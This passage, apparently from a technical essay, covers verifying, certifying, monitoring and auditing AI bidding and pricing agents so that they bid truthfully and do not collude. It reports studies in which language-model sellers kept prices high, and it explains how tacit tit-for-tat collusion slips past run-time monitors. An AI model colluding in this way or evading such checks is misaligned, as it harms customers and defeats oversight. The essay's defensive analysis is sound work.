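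Longer programs can be too large for a model checker to verify in full. *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability* (2025) describes a Connect Four program that a language model helped to write. The full game was too large to check, so the researchers fixed six opening sequences and checked the play that followed. They proved that the program wins from certain positions, but it can still lose from others.

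A trained neural policy has no readable rules, only numbers. In a common design, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Once it is known which units output 0, the whole policy is a linear formula that a solver can analyse exactly. Suppose a policy with one such unit turns a value v between 0 and 3 into

bid = v − max(0, v − 2)

The bid is v when v is at most 2, and v − (v − 2) = 2 when v is above 2. The solver therefore finds a counterexample to the claim that the policy is truthful, such as a bid of 2 when the value is 3. One unit creates two cases, but 64 units can create 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. Solvers can rule out many cases at once, though the problem is NP-hard.

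*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) separates checks of single decisions from checks of behaviour over many steps. Tools for checking single decisions are much more mature, and they are enough to verify truthful bidding in a one-shot auction, but checking for collusion requires tools that cover many steps.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checked multi-step claims about recurrent networks, which carry memory from one step to the next. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) checked board-game networks in every position that can arise.

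| Study | Network | Claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | recurrent, two layers of 32 units | a lunar lander's tilt is within a limit after ten steps | decided in 396 to 553 seconds |
| Hosseini and colleagues | recurrent, one layer of 32 units | a cart keeps a pole balanced forever | two of four checks ran out of time at 10,000 seconds |
| Garrido Merchán | 62,363 parameters | best possible play in Connect Four on a 4 × 5 board | true in all 104,399 positions |
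| Garrido Merchán | 139,361 parameters | best possible play in Othello on a 4 × 4 board | true in all 53,651 positions |

The board-game networks are the largest in the table, but their weights were set by Claude Sonnet 5 rather than learned from data. The model added separate entries for positions where its general rules failed, and a program compared each move with the best play. This comparison was impossible on full-size boards.

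Good individual decisions don't guarantee good results. In a chess endgame with king and rook against king, Garrido Merchán's network chose a legal move in all 175,168 positions and found 84.9% of the available immediate checkmates, but it won only 0.57% of complete games against an opponent that always gave the most damaging reply. Similarly, a pricing policy could pass a check on each individual price and still help keep prices high over many rounds.

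For language-model agents, the first premise cannot currently be established if the model itself has to be verified. Marzari and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in these models breaks the piecewise-linear structure that solvers rely on, and that the models' decisions depend on histories of varying length. Size is another obstacle. The small DeepSeek model in Riemer and colleagues' pricing experiments has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50,000 times as many as the Othello network. The best available option is to verify only the ordinary code around the model, such as a cap on bids. Any claim that depends on the model's output then needs an assumption about that output, as in Wang and colleagues' Lean4Agent.

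### Rivals and conditional promises

Whether an agent bids its owner's value can depend on its program alone, but whether it colludes also depends on the other agents in the market. For example, tit-for-tat does not collude with a seller that always charges Low, but it keeps prices High when paired with a copy of itself. A certificate for tit-for-tat alone therefore cannot establish whether it will collude.

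*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately may reach it together if the result requires an ability from each. For example, one of a firm's agents might read a rival's confidential prices but be unable to set any, while another sets prices but sees only public data. Neither can base prices on confidential data until they share what they know. Spera, who has a provisional patent on a method for detecting such combinations, found steps that need several abilities at once in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks.

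Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard approach. Each agent gets a contract that pairs an assumption about its surroundings, including how other agents behave, with a guarantee about the agent itself. A program satisfies the contract if the guarantee holds in every possible run where the assumption holds. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply this idea to language-model agents that use software tools in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*.

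The wording of a contract matters a great deal. Two versions for a seller in the pricing game might be:

- **Settling:** if the rival eventually settles on Low for good, so does this seller.
- **Always:** if the rival charges Low in every round, so does this seller.

| Program | Satisfies "settling"? | Satisfies "always"? |
|---|---|---|
| Always Low | yes | yes |
| Always High | no | no |
| Permanent punishment | yes | no |
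| Tit-for-tat | yes | no |
| Tit-for-tat that starts with Low | yes | yes |

The "settling" contract does not prevent collusion. Two tit-for-tat sellers both satisfy it while charging High forever, because neither ever settles on Low, so the contract's obligation never applies.

The "always" contract works, for the following reason:

1. In round 1, a seller cannot know what its rival will do. The rival may turn out to charge Low in every round, so the seller must charge Low to be sure of keeping its contract.
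2. The same is true in any later round, as long as the rival has charged Low so far.
3. If both sellers satisfy the contract, both charge Low in round 1, so both charge Low in round 2, and so on forever.

An analyst can check each program separately against its contract and still reach a conclusion about the pair, but only if both sellers have contracts. If its rival always charges High, the tit-for-tat seller that starts with Low switches to High in round 2 and stays there without breaking its promise. Xiao and colleagues' monitor would correctly report a failed assumption rather than a violation by the agent, but customers would still pay the high price.

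A single mistake can also cause lasting harm. If one of two such tit-for-tat sellers charges High once by accident, they take turns charging High from then on, because each copies the other's last price.

Contracts can include probabilities too. Suppose each of ten sellers has a 99% chance of keeping its contract for a year. The chance that at least one fails is at most 10 × 1%, so the chance that all ten keep their contracts is at least 90%, however their failures are related. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind and limits guarantees to a certified operating domain, the range of conditions in which the guarantees are valid. For a pricing agent, the domain might specify the number of rivals, the software they run and the range of costs. The paper lists the extension to several agents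 as an open problem.

Uncertainty about the market itself is easier to include. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) allows uncertain probabilities in a game and adds algorithms for such games to PRISM-games. As with a proof for a range of priors, someone still has to show that the real market's probabilities lie within the assumed range.

### The property in the formula

The formula for truthful bidding is simple, but it compares the bid with the value the owner recorded. In the second-price auction where A values the good at 3 and B values it at 2, B's owner could record a value of 1 as a favour to A. B's program would then bid 1 and still pass every check for truthfulness, and A would pay 1 instead of 2.

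People disagree about how to define collusion in a formula. A certificate can avoid this dispute by covering only a narrow property, such as "this program does not use rivals' confidential data", but a buyer may then assume it covers more.

Translating ordinary language into a formula adds further errors. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models correctly translated only 24.8% to 34.2% of ordinary-language descriptions into a formal planning language. They rate the evidence for most of their survey's main claims as very uncertain, so these figures may not apply to auctions, but the figures are still a good reason for a person to review the formula.

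A practical safeguard is to try the formula on programs whose verdict everybody agrees on. The "settling" contract fails this test because it accepts permanent punishment. Xiao and colleagues' system also checks whether any program could satisfy a contract and whether the contract's assumption could ever be true. If a contract assumed that a rival charges High and Low at the same time, every program would pass.

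### Finishing the check

Verification is undecidable for many groups of agents with private information and perfect recall, and Hosseini and colleagues prove that it is also undecidable in general for neural agents over unlimited time. These results rule out a method that works for every system, but a certifier only needs one that works for the programs being certified.

If two sellers' programs are known and remember only the last round, the check is easy. With two prices there are four possible pairs, so a pair must recur within five rounds, and the prices cycle from then on. But with 100 prices and a memory of ten rounds, there are 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ possible histories, and the cycle could take that many rounds to appear.

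AI can help verify larger programs. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), language-model agents decide how to divide a large program and what to check in each function, while a conventional checker establishes the results. The system found bugs in real drivers that the checker couldn't find when run on the whole program. However, its proofs are bounded, so they don't cover runs of unlimited length.

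A developer could also accept a less complete answer. Marzari and colleagues compare ways of mapping the inputs that make a collision-avoidance network choose an unsafe action. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports computing estimates within milliseconds for recurrent policies, including policies for cooperating agents. Such estimates help a developer find faults, but a rival could exploit the inputs they miss.

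A certifier can also refuse to certify an agent when the check doesn't finish. This protects the public from false certificates but excludes some harmless agents.

### Updates, shared models and attestation

A certificate covers one version of an agent, and small changes can affect how the agent behaves. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues presented their pricing task to the small DeepSeek model as a symbolic maths problem. The model's average price rose to 2.83 dollars, far above the monopoly price, although the market was the same.

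The simplest reply is to repeat the check after every update, which takes little effort if the check is automatic. A proof about the surrounding code, such as a proof that it caps bids, doesn't need repeating when only the language model changes. Xiao and colleagues similarly keep their contracts separate from the agent's model, so that the same contracts can be used to supervise its replacement.

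A seller's certificate can also lapse even if the seller changes nothing. If a seller's tit-for-tat agent is certified for a market where its rival always charges Low, and the rival then switches to tit-for-tat too, the certificate no longer applies. Riemer and colleagues found that their internal adjustments against collusion worked less well when only some of the sellers had them. Somebody would therefore have to keep a register of the software in each market and review certificates when that software changes.

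Sellers whose agents use the same underlying model may fail at the same time. Suppose each of two sellers has a 1% chance of breaking its contract. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both run the same model and the same situation triggers the fault, that chance can be as high as 1%. This matters for collusion, which takes at least two sellers. Riemer and colleagues ask whether firms' decisions can be independent when they delegate them to the same agent, or to similar agents with similar training data. Requiring different models would reduce the risk of identical faults, but Lee's experiments with mixed models suggest that it would not reliably prevent high prices.

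**Attestation.** An auctioneer also needs to know that the certified program is the one that is running. Some processors can provide evidence of this:

1. The certifier publishes a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anybody alters the program.
2. When the bidder's computer loads a program, the processor computes its hash.
3. The auctioneer sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs this number together with the hash, using a key built into the chip.
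4. The auctioneer checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The random number prevents the bidder from reusing an old answer. Attestation shows which program started, but not whether its inputs are true or whether the owner runs another agent alongside it. Anyone relying on it must also trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have extracted signing keys from such chips. If the agent calls a language model on a supplier's servers, the supplier has to provide attestation for the model as well.

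Idowu and colleagues describe a related problem with banning agents. A developer can change 1% of a banned model's parameters and release it as a new one, and there is no agreement on how much change makes a new agent. Hashes solve this if the market admits only listed programs, because an altered model is not on the list, but they don't help if the market admits everything except banned programs.

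### Four designs compared

| Design | Truthful bidding | Non-collusion | Main cost | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certify only the rules | proof that truthful bids are best, not that agents make them | no guarantee | one proof for each mechanism | whoever runs the auction |
| Confine the agent to a verified small policy | proof that bids match the recorded value | proof, if it covers every seller | less flexibility, and a new check after each change | the owner who records the value, and the chip's manufacturer |
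| Monitor at run time | enforceable if the monitor knows the value | only a block on listed conduct | blocked tasks and access to private data | the monitor's operator |
| Audit conduct statistically | an estimated error rate, if the auditor knows the values | evidence that prices are close to competitive, if every seller passes | many rounds, with any harm continuing meanwhile | whoever supplies the logs |

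Certifying the rules is the most mature of the four, and it now extends to auctions designed by neural networks. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (2020) adapted network verification to RegretNet. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) trained RegretNet's two networks, discarded the one that sets payments, and kept the one that allocates the good. It verified that the resulting auctions were fully strategy-proof. The networks are small, with two layers of 50 units each. Certifying the rules does not constrain a badly written agent or a bidder who makes side payments.

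Confining the agent gives the strongest guarantees, but its owner may earn less. On full-size Connect Four and Othello boards, Garrido Merchán's fixed networks lost all 1,600 games to programs that looked only three or four moves ahead. In a one-shot second-price auction, planning cannot improve on a simple policy of bidding the true value. In repeated pricing or bargaining, a rival that plans ahead could exploit a simple policy. Guaranteeing non-collusion also requires every seller in the market to accept the restriction, which the operator of a closed marketplace could demand but an ordinary shop could not.

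A monitor lets the owner keep a capable model. Xiao and colleagues' contract checks are deterministic and take far less time per action than asking another language model to judge it. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their message checker gives up formal completeness for practicality. To prevent collusion, a monitor can enforce a ban on confidential data or on messages between sellers, but sellers can still collude through tit-for-tat, which requires neither.

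An audit works with any kind of agent because it depends only on behavior. To show with 95% confidence that an agent misstates its value in fewer than one auction in 1,000, an auditor needs about 3,000 truthful bids in a row. The audited auctions must also resemble future ones, which is hard to ensure if rewording a rule can change a model's bids. Measuring regret instead would not show that an agent is truthful, since a bidder in a second-price auction can misstate its value and still have no regret.

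The designs can be combined. For a one-shot second-price auction, the auctioneer could publish a proof of the rules and admit only bidders with a short, attested program that submits the recorded value. A language model could still help the owner decide what the good is worth. This can be built with current tools, and the main remaining gap is that an owner could record a false value. For language-model sellers in an open market, no combination of the four designs proves that the sellers will not collude, so a regulator would have to rely on tests and audits.

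### Whether certification should be mandatory

Riemer and colleagues want their behavioural tests to be compulsory for reasoning agents that make market decisions. They point out that firms that hold back from using powerful agents may fall behind competitors. This is a reason not to make the scheme voluntary, since the firms that stand to gain most from high prices would have the least reason to join.

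Riemer and colleagues also consider the argument that certification may be premature and burdensome while models are improving so quickly. Regulators could instead allow gradual deployment with monitoring, transparency duties and penalties for proven harm. Riemer and colleagues reply that penalties after the event require a visible violation, which their agents don't leave behind. This is a strong objection to enforcement that looks for evidence of intent, but a weaker one to regret audits, which don't need such evidence. However, an audit may take so long that much of the harm is done before it ends.

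Public procurement offers a less demanding precedent. Idowu and colleagues describe certificates of independent bid determination, in which firms legally attest that they have not consulted their competitors about a bid. A similar declaration could state which program sets a firm's prices, what data it uses and who else uses the same supplier. It would not prevent tacit collusion, but prosecutors could charge a firm that lied with making a false statement, without having to prove an agreement on prices.
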